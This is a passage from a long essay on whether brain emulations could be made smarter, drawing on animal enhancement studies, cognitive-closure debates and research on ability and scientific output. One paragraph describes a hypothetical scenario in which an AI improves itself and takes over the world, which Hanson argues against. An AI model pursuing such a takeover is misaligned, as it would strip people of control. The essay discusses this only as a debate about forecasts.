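The best-known case involves the NMDA receptor, a channel in the synapse that helps the brain form memories. It opens fully only when the sending cell releases its signal while the receiving cell is already active. The synapse then becomes stronger, which is one way the brain learns that two events go together. In young animals, many of these receptors contain NR2B, a part that keeps the channel open for longer and is less common in adults.

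Tang and colleagues (1999), in *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice*, gave mice extra copies of the NR2B gene that were active in the forebrain. They let each mouse explore two objects for five minutes and later replaced one of them. A mouse that remembers the remaining object spends more time exploring the new one. Altered and ordinary mice did equally well after an hour. The altered mice remembered better after one day and after three days, but not after a week. They also learned to find a hidden platform in a pool of water in fewer trials. They formed stronger memories of places where they had received a shock, but lost the fear faster once the shocks stopped.

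The effect seems robust, since the same laboratory later found similar improvements in old mice and in rats. But in 2001, another group reported that the altered mice responded more strongly to lasting pain from inflammation, although their response to brief pain was normal. The forebrain uses NMDA receptors for both memory and pain, so a change that strengthens one may strengthen the other.

*Forebrain engraftment by human glial progenitor cells enhances synaptic plasticity and learning in adult mice* (Han et al., 2013) describes an experiment that transplanted human cells instead. Glia are brain cells that support neurons and affect how synapses work, and some human glia are much larger and more complex than a mouse's. The researchers injected newborn mice with human cells that produce glia. By adulthood, the human cells had spread through much of the forebrain. The mice learned to associate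 a tone with a shock faster and made fewer errors in a maze. Mice that received glial cells from other mice showed no such improvement, so the surgery alone was not responsible. Han and colleagues didn't report an obvious drawback for the animals, but the mice had to lack normal immune defences to accept the human cells, and could live only in protected conditions.

Other researchers have added genes that only humans have. ARHGAP11B, which arose after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, makes certain stem cells in the developing brain divide more often, producing more neurons. In 2020, researchers put it into marmoset fetuses, which developed a larger and more folded cortex. They ended the pregnancies before birth for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how the monkeys would have behaved. Xing and colleagues (2021) made mice with the same gene and let them grow up. The adults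 had a larger cortex and were better at replacing something they had learned with something new. They were also less anxious, which might be dangerous for a mouse that lives near predators.

These experiments show that a healthy mouse brain can be improved, at least for laboratory tests. They are weaker evidence that a human brain can be, because people already have human glia and ARHGAP11B, so two of the three changes only made mice slightly more like us. Only the NR2B experiment changed something that engineers might also try to increase in a human brain. Remembering an object for three days instead of one is also very different from having better ideas.

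### If it would help, why didn't it evolve?

Mice could presumably have evolved to make more NR2B as adults, since their young already do, so it is puzzling that they didn't. The same puzzle applies to any simple improvement to the human brain. If a small change would make people more intelligent, and intelligence is useful, the change should have spread through natural selection long ago.

In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig (2011) argue that most cognitive improvements have drawbacks. Sometimes the drawback affects the same ability that was improved. Attention is an example, because someone who focuses too hard on one thing will miss others that matter. Stimulant drugs tend to help people who concentrate poorly, but can make people who already concentrate well perform worse.

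In other cases, improving one ability impairs another. Better memory, for example, can be harmful, as in people with post-traumatic stress disorder, who suffer because they can't stop remembering. Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for decades, could recall long lists years later but had trouble following the general meaning of a story, because each word called up vivid images.

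Some genetic evidence also fits a trade-off. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* compared siblings with different genetic liabilities to various disorders. At 16, those with a greater liability to autism had slightly higher general ability, by about 1.4 IQ points per standard deviation of liability. Liability to the other disorders had no within-family effect that remained significant after correction for the number of tests, so the study does not clearly show a general trade-off between intelligence and mental health.

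Hills and Hertwig's argument suggests that a very able emulation would be especially hard to improve. A drug or setting that helps the average person may work by moving them towards the best level, which an outstanding scientist may already have reached.

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) treat the puzzle as a test that any proposed enhancement should pass. They describe three kinds of answer that would justify trying an enhancement.

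The first is that circumstances have changed. The brain accounts for about 2 percent of a person's weight but uses about 20 percent of the energy the body needs at rest. A slightly better brain that needed much more food could have caused our ancestors to starve, but most people in rich countries could easily get the extra food. Modern life also rewards abilities that hardly mattered in the past, such as reading and sitting still to work on abstract problems.

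Another possible answer is that natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which is not always what people want. A change that made someone a much better mathematician but less interested in having children would disappear from a population, even if everyone who had it was glad of it.

Finally, evolution may be unable to reach the better design because it works through small changes, each of which has to be good enough to survive. In the human eye, the nerve fibres lie in front of the cells that detect light and leave a blind spot where they pass through the retina. An octopus's eye has no such blind spot, but evolving from our design to that one would require many intermediate versions that see worse. Selection also removes slightly harmful mutations only slowly, and new ones appear in every generation, which is why Hsu can expect so many to remain.

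Hsu's proposal passes the test better than raising NR2B in mice does. We don't need a trade-off to explain why evolution hadn't already removed a harmful mutation. But NR2B levels fall as mice grow up, apparently under the control of their own genes, so evolution could easily have kept them high. The extra sensitivity to pain may be part of the reason it didn't, or an adult brain may need to protect what it has already learned.

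### Which limits would software remove?

Some of the constraints that limited the human brain would not apply to emulations, because emulations are not born and have no skulls. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and an adult's brain has to fit inside a skull that the neck can carry.

An emulated brain would not need food, but every simulated neuron would still need hardware and electricity. Employers would have to decide whether an extra billion neurons would be more useful in a larger brain or as part of another copy. If doubling a brain's size doubled its cost, a firm would build the larger brain only for work that it did better than two ordinary ones.

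Software removes some of the limits that wiring places on brain size, but not all of them. If a brain doubles its number of neurons and each still connects to the same fraction of the others, the number of connections quadruples. As a real brain grows this way, the fibres soon take up most of the space, and signals take longer to cross the brain. Larger brains therefore tend to connect each neuron to a smaller share of the rest. In software, two cells on opposite sides of a brain can exchange signals as if they were neighbours, because the delay is a number that can be set in the model. But the computer still has to deliver four times as many signals, and at very high speeds, distances inside the hardware start to matter again.

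Other limits may come from the work a brain does rather than from what it is made of, and any such limits would affect an emulation just as much.

One constraint on improving the brain is stability. Neurons excite one another, and a brain has to keep that activity from spreading out of control. Epileptic seizures happen when it fails. Adding connections or making synapses strengthen more easily makes runaway activity more likely unless something else counteracts it. Engineers could add inhibition to compensate, but too much of it would cancel the benefit.

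More capacity also makes attention harder. A mind that can hold twenty things at once instead of four or five has 190 pairs to consider, compared with at most ten. Some of those pairs might lead to a discovery, but most would be distractions. The larger mind would need to be better at ignoring things, and nobody knows whether the brain's existing method would work at that scale.

Another possible limit is overfitting, which happens when a learner treats accidents in its experience as if they were rules. A student who memorises every past exam question, including the misprints, may do worse on a new exam than one who understood the main ideas. In principle, a larger network is at more risk because it can memorise more of these accidental details. Limited memory may help people partly by forcing them to look for general rules. Very large artificial neural networks often generalise better than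 smaller ones, which suggests that the danger is less serious than it sounds. However, these networks usually learn from far more examples than one person meets in a lifetime. An emulation could practise for longer than any human, but much of what it needs to learn about the world would depend on events it could not speed up.

I therefore expect software to help most with changes in size, because those burden the body most. It would help less with changes in settings such as the level of NR2B. Those would have added little burden, so evolution presumably selected against them for some other reason.

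### Humans and chimpanzees

The largest known improvement in how well brains like ours think happened after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, around six or seven million years ago. A human brain has about three times the volume of a chimpanzee's. The cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language, has about 16 billion neurons in humans and perhaps 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees.

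The number of neurons in the cortex explains better than brain weight why elephants aren't smarter than people. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex. Whales fit this explanation less well, since one count found about 37 billion neurons in the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the human number. The way neurons connect and what an animal can do with its thoughts must also matter.

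If having two or three times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees is why humans can build particle accelerators and not just termite sticks, doubling the number again might have equally dramatic results. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He pointed out that brains grew about fourfold during human evolution, while the resulting gain in ability seems much larger. He saw no sign that each increase brought less than the one before.

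Hanson reads the same history differently in a passage of *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. He claims that human and primate brains differ only modestly, and that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. In his view, the difference let groups accumulate inventions faster but did not at first make individuals much better at anything. A commenter complained that the works Hanson cites support his claims less strongly than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

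Culture could turn a small difference between species into a huge one because it has what Hanson calls a "threshold effect". If each generation passes on a fraction r of its skills and invents one new skill, the number of skills settles at 1/(1 − r). That is two skills if half survive each generation, ten if 90 percent do, and a hundred if 99 percent do. A species only slightly better at teaching and copying could therefore end up with ten times as much knowledge, even though its members were hardly any cleverer.

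Experiments with young children support part of this. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical problems, which involved space, quantities and causes. They did much better at social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. Adults would easily beat chimpanzees at the physical problems too, but the experiment can't show how much of that later gap comes from culture and how much from brain development after that age.

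Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees acquire very little of it when people offer it to them. Several psychologists in the twentieth century raised chimpanzees much as they would have raised children. Some of the animals learned to use over a hundred signs, and the adopted son of a chimpanzee called Washoe learned dozens from her and other chimpanzees. But none came close to the language of an ordinary three-year-old. Something about the human brain makes human culture possible, even if culture then produced most of our advantage over chimpanzees.

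The disagreement matters for emulations because they would already have human culture. If the crucial change was a threshold in the ability to learn from others, our ancestors crossed it long ago, and more brainpower might bring only the modest gains that Hanson expects from tweaks. If larger brains also improved what individuals could work out for themselves, the gains might continue. Another reason Hanson expects modest gains is that he thinks many separate modules contribute to each mental task, so improving any one would help only a little.

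Fossils show that brain size stopped increasing some time in the last few hundred thousand years. Perhaps extra neurons no longer helped, in which case enlarging an emulated brain would probably achieve little. Or perhaps they still helped, but mothers could not give birth to babies with larger heads or find enough food to support larger brains. Emulation would remove those limits.

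## Are there things a human kind of mind could never understand, however long it had?

If nobody finds a way to improve emulations, their only advantages over people will be speed and numbers. With enough time, those advantages may let them solve any problem. But there may be ideas that no human mind could have, and an exact copy of a human mind could not have them either.

### A thousand years as a dog

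Vinge raised this problem when he argued that a better mind would be more than a faster one. He asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" and clearly expected the answer to be no.

His question implies that a dog would not discover in a thousand years that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and neither would a million dogs. Extra time and extra dogs only add more of the thinking that dogs already do. By the same reasoning, if some possible mind is as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, it will have insights that people cannot reach by thinking faster or in larger groups. Unaltered emulations could then never understand part of science.

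The claim about dogs is hard to dispute. The world's hundreds of millions of dogs together live through a thousand years of dog life every minute or two, and none has shown any sign of understanding prime numbers. They can't build on one another's work, as a single dog with a thousand-year memory could build on its own. But an ordinary dog has ten years or more to build on what it knows and doesn't get far.

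As with chimpanzees, part of the gap comes from culture. But dogs have lived among people for more than ten thousand years without learning any mathematics, so their brains must account for much of the gap.

It is much less clear that any mind could be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. Such a mind would need ideas that people cannot have at all. Solving our problems faster or with fewer mistakes would not be enough.

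### Why there might be a ceiling

The philosopher Colin McGinn coined the term "cognitive closure" for this kind of limit. By his definition, a mind is closed to some feature of the world if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that feature. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, explain that this is a strong claim because the limit must meet three conditions. It must come from the mind itself. People can't see past the edge of the visible universe, but no other creature in our position could either, so that doesn't count. The limit must also hold in principle, which excludes questions people leave unanswered for lack of time or money. Finally, it must be complete, so that this kind of mind could never produce a true theory of the thing in question.

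The linguist Noam Chomsky makes a similar distinction between "problems", which people have not solved but could, and "mysteries", which they never could. One of his examples is that rats can learn many mazes well, but no amount of practice would teach them one where the right path depends on prime numbers. Chomsky considers it a truism that people have limits too. A brain needs some built-in structure to learn anything, and a structure that makes some ideas easy to learn will make others hard or impossible. On his view, children learn their first language from a few years of patchy evidence because their brains consider only certain kinds of grammar, so the same brains would do badly with a very different kind of language.

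*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) describes several related arguments for limits to human understanding before criticising them. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that our ancestors did not need to understand the whole universe to survive and have children, so natural selection would not have favoured brains that could. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argues, without relying on evolution, that every finite mind has its own structure, which rules out some thoughts. If he is right, a superintelligence would have blind spots too, though not necessarily the same ones as ours.

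McGinn thinks the link between mind and brain is one of the things we are closed to. In his view, people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine. This works well for clocks and chemical reactions. He argues that it can't work for consciousness, because experiences are not built from brain cells in a way that this kind of thinking could follow. He believes that consciousness has a natural explanation, which a differently built mind might be able to find, so in *Mysterianism Revisited* he denies that reality contains a separate, mysterious part.

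Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives an example that avoids some of the difficulties with the dog comparison. People with congenital amusia have language, education and normal intelligence, but they cannot recognise simple tunes. Thinking a thousand times faster would not let them hear a melody as other people do. Bostrom suggests that humans may all lack other useful abilities. A mind with those abilities would be qualitatively smarter than ours.

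### Have people already crossed the line?

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind could be as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. He compares this ability to other systems that became universal through a fairly small change. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but we can write any whole number with today's ten digits because the value of each digit depends on its place. No later notation could express more whole numbers, although it might express them more briefly. Deutsch thinks our ancestors' ability to explain things became universal in a similar way. Minds might still differ in speed and memory, but people can increase both by building computers.

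In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a related argument based on the difference between two kinds of machine in the theory of computation. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can tell whether a number is even, but it can't check whether the brackets in a very long formula match, because it can't count more open brackets than it has states. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is a finite automaton with an unlimited tape to write notes on. The tape lets it match any number of brackets and run any other computer's program.

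Aaronson says that no machines are as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata, because "there is a ceiling to computational expressive power". Above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, though some do it more slowly. He concludes that people could understand a civilisation of much faster minds, but only by replaying its history in extreme slow motion.

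Aaronson doubts that minds more intelligent than ours would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs, but he does not deny that such minds could exist. In another post, he considers it plausible that people will eventually have to decide whether to create them.

By these definitions, a human brain on its own is a finite automaton, because it can store only a finite amount of information. A person becomes universal only with a supply of paper, so Aaronson's threshold separates people from dogs only because people know how to use it.

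Deutsch's argument has a bigger gap. Turing showed that a universal machine can run any program it is given, but the argument requires people to be able to come up with every explanation themselves. That is a much stronger claim, and no theorem supports it.

In mathematics, unlimited patience could make up for a lack of ideas. Checking a fully formal proof is mechanical, so someone could write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each one proves the theorem. If a proof exists, this method will eventually find it. But if the shortest proof is 1,000 characters long and uses an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1,699 strings of that length, compared with only about 10^80 atoms in the visible universe.

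Outside mathematics, even unlimited time may not be enough to understand everything. For example, a list of every possible theory of consciousness would include the true one, but no mechanical check could identify it.

### One second of thought in 32 million years

Aaronson's slow motion would be very slow. Suppose a mind far better than ours performs 10^15 computing steps a second, and you have its complete program. If you carried out one step a second with a pencil and enough paper, simulating one second of the mind's thought would take you 10^15 seconds, or about 32 million years.

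An emulation of you running at a million times your speed would finish in about 32 calendar years, but it would live through 32 million subjective years. If each copy had to retire after 200 subjective years, you would need 160,000 copies working one after another.

One second is hardly enough time to have an important idea. If the mind needed an hour, the same relay of copies would take about 114,000 calendar years to simulate that hour. A million such relays working in parallel could do it in about 42 days, but only if the work divided perfectly between them.

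They would also need somewhere to keep their notes. Suppose the mind's state at any moment consists of 10^14 two-digit numbers, fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain. At 2,000 digits a page, writing the state down once would take 100 billion pages. If they used one side of each sheet, the stack would be about 10,000 kilometres high, and they would have one second to find the right page for each step.

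Nobody would do this in practice, least of all an emulation. If each second of an emulation's thought takes 10^15 computing steps, and it works through one step per second by hand, its hardware performs 10^15 steps for each of those steps. The same hardware could run the better mind at full speed instead. The example only shows that a human mind could, in principle, carry out any computation that the better mind can.

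### Would following the steps be understanding?

During this simulation, you see only instructions such as "add the number on this page to the number on that one." After 32 million years, you might still not know what the mind had been thinking about.

The philosopher John Searle used a similar example in 1980 to argue that computers do not understand anything. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Some philosophers reply that the person and the rule book together understand Chinese, even though the person doesn't. Even if they are right, you would not understand the better mind's idea, though you and your notes together might.

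Another reason not to count simulating a mind as understanding it is that an animal could follow a program's rules without understanding what the program does. Mathematicians have designed universal machines with only about two dozen rules, each of which specifies what to write and where to move after reading a certain symbol. With enough training, a dog might learn to follow those rules by pressing pedals. If it lived long enough and never ran out of tape, it could run a program that solves calculus problems, but it still wouldn't understand calculus. If simulating a mind were the same as understanding it, a dog could reach a human insight after all, given a few billion years.

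Unlike the dog, a person can study the steps. You could stop the simulation, change a number and see what happened. You might notice that one group of numbers changes whenever the mind considers a triangle. Programmers do this when they work out that a million steps of an unfamiliar program amount to "sort the list by date". They can then forget the steps and think about what the sorted list is for.

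You would probably understand the better mind's idea if you could find a summary like this for each of its parts, and further summaries of how the parts fit together, all small enough for a human mind to take in. People have broken down many large theories this way, but the theory of computation doesn't guarantee that every idea can be broken into pieces that small. I think the disagreement over human limits is mostly about whether there are ideas that can't be.

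In a 1998 exchange, Hanson argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, but his intuition was still that people could not understand superhuman minds. He had also come to find a more moderate view plausible, in which the part of a superhuman mind that makes decisions might be no deeper than a human being but would draw on a much larger and more complicated set of unconscious processes. To us, such a mind would seem to have extraordinarily good intuition. We could perhaps follow its decisions but not how it arrived at its hunches, much as a beginner at chess can follow a grandmaster's moves without seeing how the grandmaster thought of them.

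### Brains with notebooks

Few people can multiply 4,827 by 396 in their heads, because there are more intermediate results than they can keep in mind at once. A ten-year-old can do it on paper by writing those results down and thinking about only a couple of digits at a time. Good notation helps too, since the same calculation is much harder in Roman numerals.

Boudry and his co-authors answer McGinn and Chomsky by pointing to this kind of help, arguing that the case for closure usually concerns a single brain with no equipment, and that the limits of such a brain matter little for science. People can't see ultraviolet light or X-rays, but they have built instruments that turn both into visible images. Scientists can't work out the climate's behaviour in their heads, but they can with a computer model. Other people are a kind of equipment too, since a group can understand a discovery that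 none of its members understands in full.

People can also combine these tools in new ways and invent more of them. Boudry and his co-authors imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have concluded that people would never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics, because human brains had evolved to deal with slow, medium-sized objects. People now have accurate theories of both, although their brains have hardly changed. Anyone who calls something a permanent mystery must therefore show that no combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, would help.

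#### Having a theory and grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry's other objection is that McGinn confuses being unable to find the true theory of something with being unable to make intuitive sense of that theory once people have found it.

The tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, shows the difference between picturing something and working out facts about it. Nobody can picture a tesseract as easily as a cube, but anyone can work out how many edges it has. Moving a cube in a fourth direction produces a tesseract, just as moving a square in a third direction produces a cube. The cube has 12 edges at the start of the move and 12 at the end, and each of its 8 corners traces out another edge, so a tesseract has 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 edges. Similarly, people with amusia can compare two printed scores and tell whether the tunes are the same.

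Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence concerns only what makes intuitive sense to us. He describes how bewildering it is to think about the mind and the brain, but physicists find quantum mechanics bewildering too, and its predictions are extremely accurate. Feeling that we understand a theory also doesn't guarantee that it is true. For centuries, astronomers clearly understood the theory that the sun goes round the earth.

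Intuition can improve as well. Boudry and his co-authors point out that experienced physicists often sense that a result in quantum mechanics is wrong before they do the calculation. They develop this sense partly through analogies, which can build on earlier ones. The physicist Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, which Newton had explained by comparing a planet to a cannonball fired from a mountain so fast that it never lands.

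Science can sometimes establish a result without anyone grasping the whole argument for it. In 1976, mathematicians proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases, too many for anyone to hold in mind. Riegler (1998), in *The end of science*, calls work of this kind "externalized deductions". He argues that human reasoning limits both the stories and the mathematics that scientists use, but that computers let them go further.

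### What the equipment leaves out

McGinn's defenders could answer that he was asking for a theory people can understand. His definition of closure mentions understanding a theory, not just having one. If a computer produced equations that predicted exactly which brain states go with which experiences, and nobody could see why they held, he could say that the mystery remained. But as Vlerick and Boudry note, McGinn accepts that people have access to modern physics, however strange it seems, so he would have to explain why equations are enough in physics but not for consciousness.

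Philosophers also dispute whether animals are a fair comparison. Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel object that a dog can't even understand the question of what electrons are, whereas people do understand the questions that McGinn calls mysteries. Dennett argues that asking a question is the first step towards answering it. Demircioğlu (2016), in *On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure*, replies that this objection works only against closure that depends on language, and that animals have other kinds of limits. Chomsky's rat may be an example, since it keeps trying to solve the maze without being able to put the problem into words.

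Dennett's objection also applies only to questions that somebody has asked. The best candidates for closure may be questions that have never occurred to anyone, just as dogs don't wonder about prime numbers. This weakens the argument from history too, because a list of puzzles that people once found baffling and later solved can't include the ones they never noticed.

But I think the main weakness of the equipment argument is that paper and computers don't decide what to do next. A notebook can store two facts for decades, but someone still has to think of them together.

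Suppose an emulated scientist has 10,000 notes, and the solution to a problem depends on seeing how two of them are connected. There are about 50 million pairs. At one pair a minute, eight hours a day, considering them all would take 285 subjective years, or about 15 weeks of calendar time at a speed-up of 1,000. If the solution depends on three notes, there are about 167 billion combinations, and the same search would take 950 calendar years. With four notes, it would take more than two million calendar years.

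Real scientists don't search this way, because they have a sense of which notes are worth comparing. A qualitatively smarter mind might have more of that sense. A computer could search for the scientist, but someone would have to tell it how to recognise a promising combination.

None of this proves that anything is beyond human understanding, and Boudry and his co-authors don't claim to have proved the opposite. They accept that people may never fully understand some things, but they expect the limit to feel more like a swamp than a wall, with each step taking more effort than the last. If they are right, emulations would be well suited to the problem, because speed and copying are ways of adding effort, though neither would help with a limit that no amount of effort could overcome.

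### Three kinds of ceiling

People who ask whether human minds have limits may have any of three ceilings in mind, and emulation affects each of them differently.

Some problems are impossible for every mind. Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, you could write a second program that takes any program as input, uses the first one to find out whether the input would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program would stop if and only if it didn't stop. That is a contradiction, so the first program can't exist.

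As far as anyone knows, no physical device can do better. An emulation is a program, so this limit applies to it and to any superintelligence that runs on a computer. If the emulation works as well as its original, the limit must apply to the original too. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that human mathematicians can do things that no program can. If he were right, no program could fully emulate them.

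Other problems are solvable in principle but would take too long, and here emulations have an advantage over people. Suppose a problem can be solved only by checking every possible selection from a list of items. Each extra item doubles the number of selections. A person checking one selection a second without a break could finish a list of 24 items in a year. An emulation running a million times faster could finish a list of 44 in the same time, and a million such emulations could finish a list of 64. A trillion times as much thinking adds only 40 items to the list.

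A cleverer mind might find a shortcut that avoids most of the checking, but a shortcut may not always exist. Most computer scientists believe that some problems are very hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check, but nobody has proved this. If they are right, even a superintelligence could not solve large enough versions of these problems.

There may be ideas that other minds could understand but people could not. If so, an unaltered emulation would have the same limit as the person it was copied from, because it would form concepts in the same ways. For example, if the philosopher Colin McGinn is right that humans cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness, an emulation of him could not understand it either, however fast it ran.

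Emulations might still benefit from ideas they could not understand. If they built a more intelligent machine, as Chalmers suggests they might, they could ask it for predictions, test them, and use the ones that proved correct, even if they never understood the reasons behind them.

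## How much does scientific progress depend on how intelligent the researchers are?

Hanson told his questioner on Reddit that smarter emulations might not make much difference, but he gave no reasons. *The Age of Em* contains several, in a list of fifteen claims that Muehlhauser quotes. Four of the claims concern research. Hanson thinks research today may be underfunded, but not vastly so, and that most economic progress does not come from basic research. He also claims that a few geniuses do not account for most research progress, and that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work.

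### What Hanson was arguing against

Hanson aimed the list at a scenario in which a small team finds a powerful improvement to its AI, which helps it find more. Within days or months, the AI is better at innovation (or theft) than the rest of the world put together, and it takes over the world. For this to happen, one machine would have to make discoveries faster than millions of researchers, some of them with AIs of their own.

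These claims are weaker arguments against the idea that smarter emulations would speed up science. If better minds doubled the pace of research everywhere, nobody would take over the world, but science would make two centuries of progress in one century. Hanson could be right that greater intelligence does not make research "vastly" more productive and still be wrong that it makes little difference.

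His point is about economic progress, not scientific progress. Factories and shops get better mostly through small improvements that their own staff make, so a country could learn much more physics without becoming much richer.

The claim about geniuses depends on how many people count as "a few". In 1926, the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists who write n papers falls roughly in proportion to 1/n². By this rule, if nobody writes more than 100 papers, about 6 percent of authors write ten or more, and together they write 45 percent of all papers. But 6 percent of the world's researchers is hundreds of thousands of people.

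Hanson also says that because intelligent people earn only modestly more than others, believers in a sudden takeover have to assume that wages greatly understate what intelligent people contribute to innovation. In basic science, wages probably do understate it. For example, a mathematician whose theorem is later used to secure bank transfers receives nothing from the banks. Able people's discoveries are a better measure than their wages of what ability is worth in research.

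### Do differences at the very top matter?

*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reviews one long-running attempt to do this. Since the 1970s, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has given 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university entrance exam meant for people about four years older. The study tests them early because nearly all of them would have scored close to full marks at 17, and researchers could not have told the very able from the exceptional.

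One analysis divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 percent for their age, into quarters by score. More than 25 years later, those in the highest quarter were more likely than those in the lowest to have a doctorate, a patent or a scientific publication. Even the lowest quarter had done far better than the general population. Lubinski and Benbow report similar results when researchers compared people with the same level of education from universities of similar standing. They conclude that there is no threshold above which more ability stops helping.

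The size of the advantage in ability matters too. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) followed 1,650 people from the top 1 percent in mathematical reasoning for about four decades, by which time 4.1 percent had earned tenure at a major research university. Lubinski and Benbow give figures for two groups, of 320 and 259 people, from the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. Researchers followed both groups' careers for about three decades.

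| Group | Tenure at a research university | At least one patent |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | 4.1% | Not comparable |
| Top 1 in 10,000, first group | 7.5% | 15% |
| Top 1 in 10,000, second group | 4.3% | 9% |

If ability follows a bell curve, people in the top 1 in 10,000 are on average about 1.3 SDs, or about 19 IQ points, above those in the top 1 percent. That difference was associated with anything from no improvement to a near doubling in the chance of tenure. The groups are not perfectly matched, because the top 1 in 10,000 had about ten years less to get tenure. People whose main strength was verbal may also have preferred law or writing to science.

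Tenure is also a crude measure, because universities give it both to competent chemists and to those who transform chemistry. The data therefore show that greater ability helps people reach top positions in science, but they provide little evidence of how much more an exceptional person achieves once there.

#### Which ability?

Different abilities also lead to different kinds of achievement. In the study, 563 participants took a test of spatial reasoning, such as imagining how an object looks from another side. Those who held patents by age 48 had tended, at 13, to be better at spatial than at verbal reasoning, while those who had published in the humanities had tended to be better at verbal reasoning. People who had published in science and engineering had tended to be strong in mathematical, verbal and spatial reasoning. Together, the three scores explained 18 percent of the variation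 in the kind of work people had produced.

An emulation with one greatly improved ability might therefore not become a better scientist overall. Someone who could rotate any molecule in her head might design better drugs, but she would be no better at choosing which disease to study.

#### The wider population

In ordinary samples, the connection between ability and achievement looks weak. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) cites a pooled analysis that found a correlation of 0.16 between cognitive ability and creative achievement in general, or 0.21 after correction for unreliable measures. The uncorrected correlation for scientific achievement was 0.19. If that is right, people 2 SDs above average in ability are only about 0.4 SDs above average in scientific achievement.

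The similarity between 0.16 and 0.19 fits Hanson's claim that intelligence is not vastly more useful in research than elsewhere. But most of the studies relied on a single questionnaire in which people reported their own achievements, and the analysis left out samples of gifted students. Few people in the general population have made a scientific discovery, so a survey of them mostly compares people who have done no research.

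Wai and Brown also looked for a threshold and found little consistent evidence of one. Studies that reported a threshold were often small and disagreed about where it was. Children with high ability often achieved nothing remarkable later, but people with below-average ability rarely had major creative achievements. That suggests ability is one of several things a scientist needs, and raising it alone would often have little effect on someone who lacked the others.

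### Olympiad scores and later research

Mathematics is the easiest science in which to study exceptional ability, because it needs little equipment and has a worldwide competition for teenagers. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Contestants attempt six problems worth a total of 42 points. The average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11.

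Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematical papers and 4.3 percent more citations. A score one standard deviation higher corresponds to about a third more papers and 60 percent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones.

The differences were greatest for the rarest achievements. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics departments. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that talent may matter even more for exceptional research than for routine work. If so, paper counts will understate the value of greater talent. The fifty-fold figure is uncertain, though, because only about 0.2 percent of the contestants, or around ten people, won a Fields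 Medal.

Opportunity also mattered a great deal. Contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34 percent fewer papers and receive 56 percent fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same score. By the estimates above, this is about the same disadvantage as scoring 13 points lower, which is more than one standard deviation. Some contestants from low-income countries may have preferred better-paid work, or trained harder for the contest and so had less talent than their scores suggested. But poor universities and lack of money probably kept many of them out of research.

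Emulation could remove such obstacles for anyone who had a copy made, but employers would first have to find the people who had been held back. If they chose only from today's famous professors, they would miss the people who never had the chance to become one.

### When a star scientist dies

Studies of individual careers can overstate how much science as a whole gains from its best people. The better of two candidates gets the post, the grant and the credit, but the other might have done nearly the same work. To estimate the gain to science as a whole, researchers have studied what happens to a field when it loses its best people.

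*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. A computer program identified their subfields by comparing the words and subject labels of papers. The study then matched these subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists had not died, and compared how the two sets developed.

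After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published about 21 percent fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison would predict, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more. Overall output in the subfield rose by about 5 percent, an increase too small and uncertain to distinguish from no change. Within five years, the non-collaborators' extra papers had made up for the collaborators' decline.

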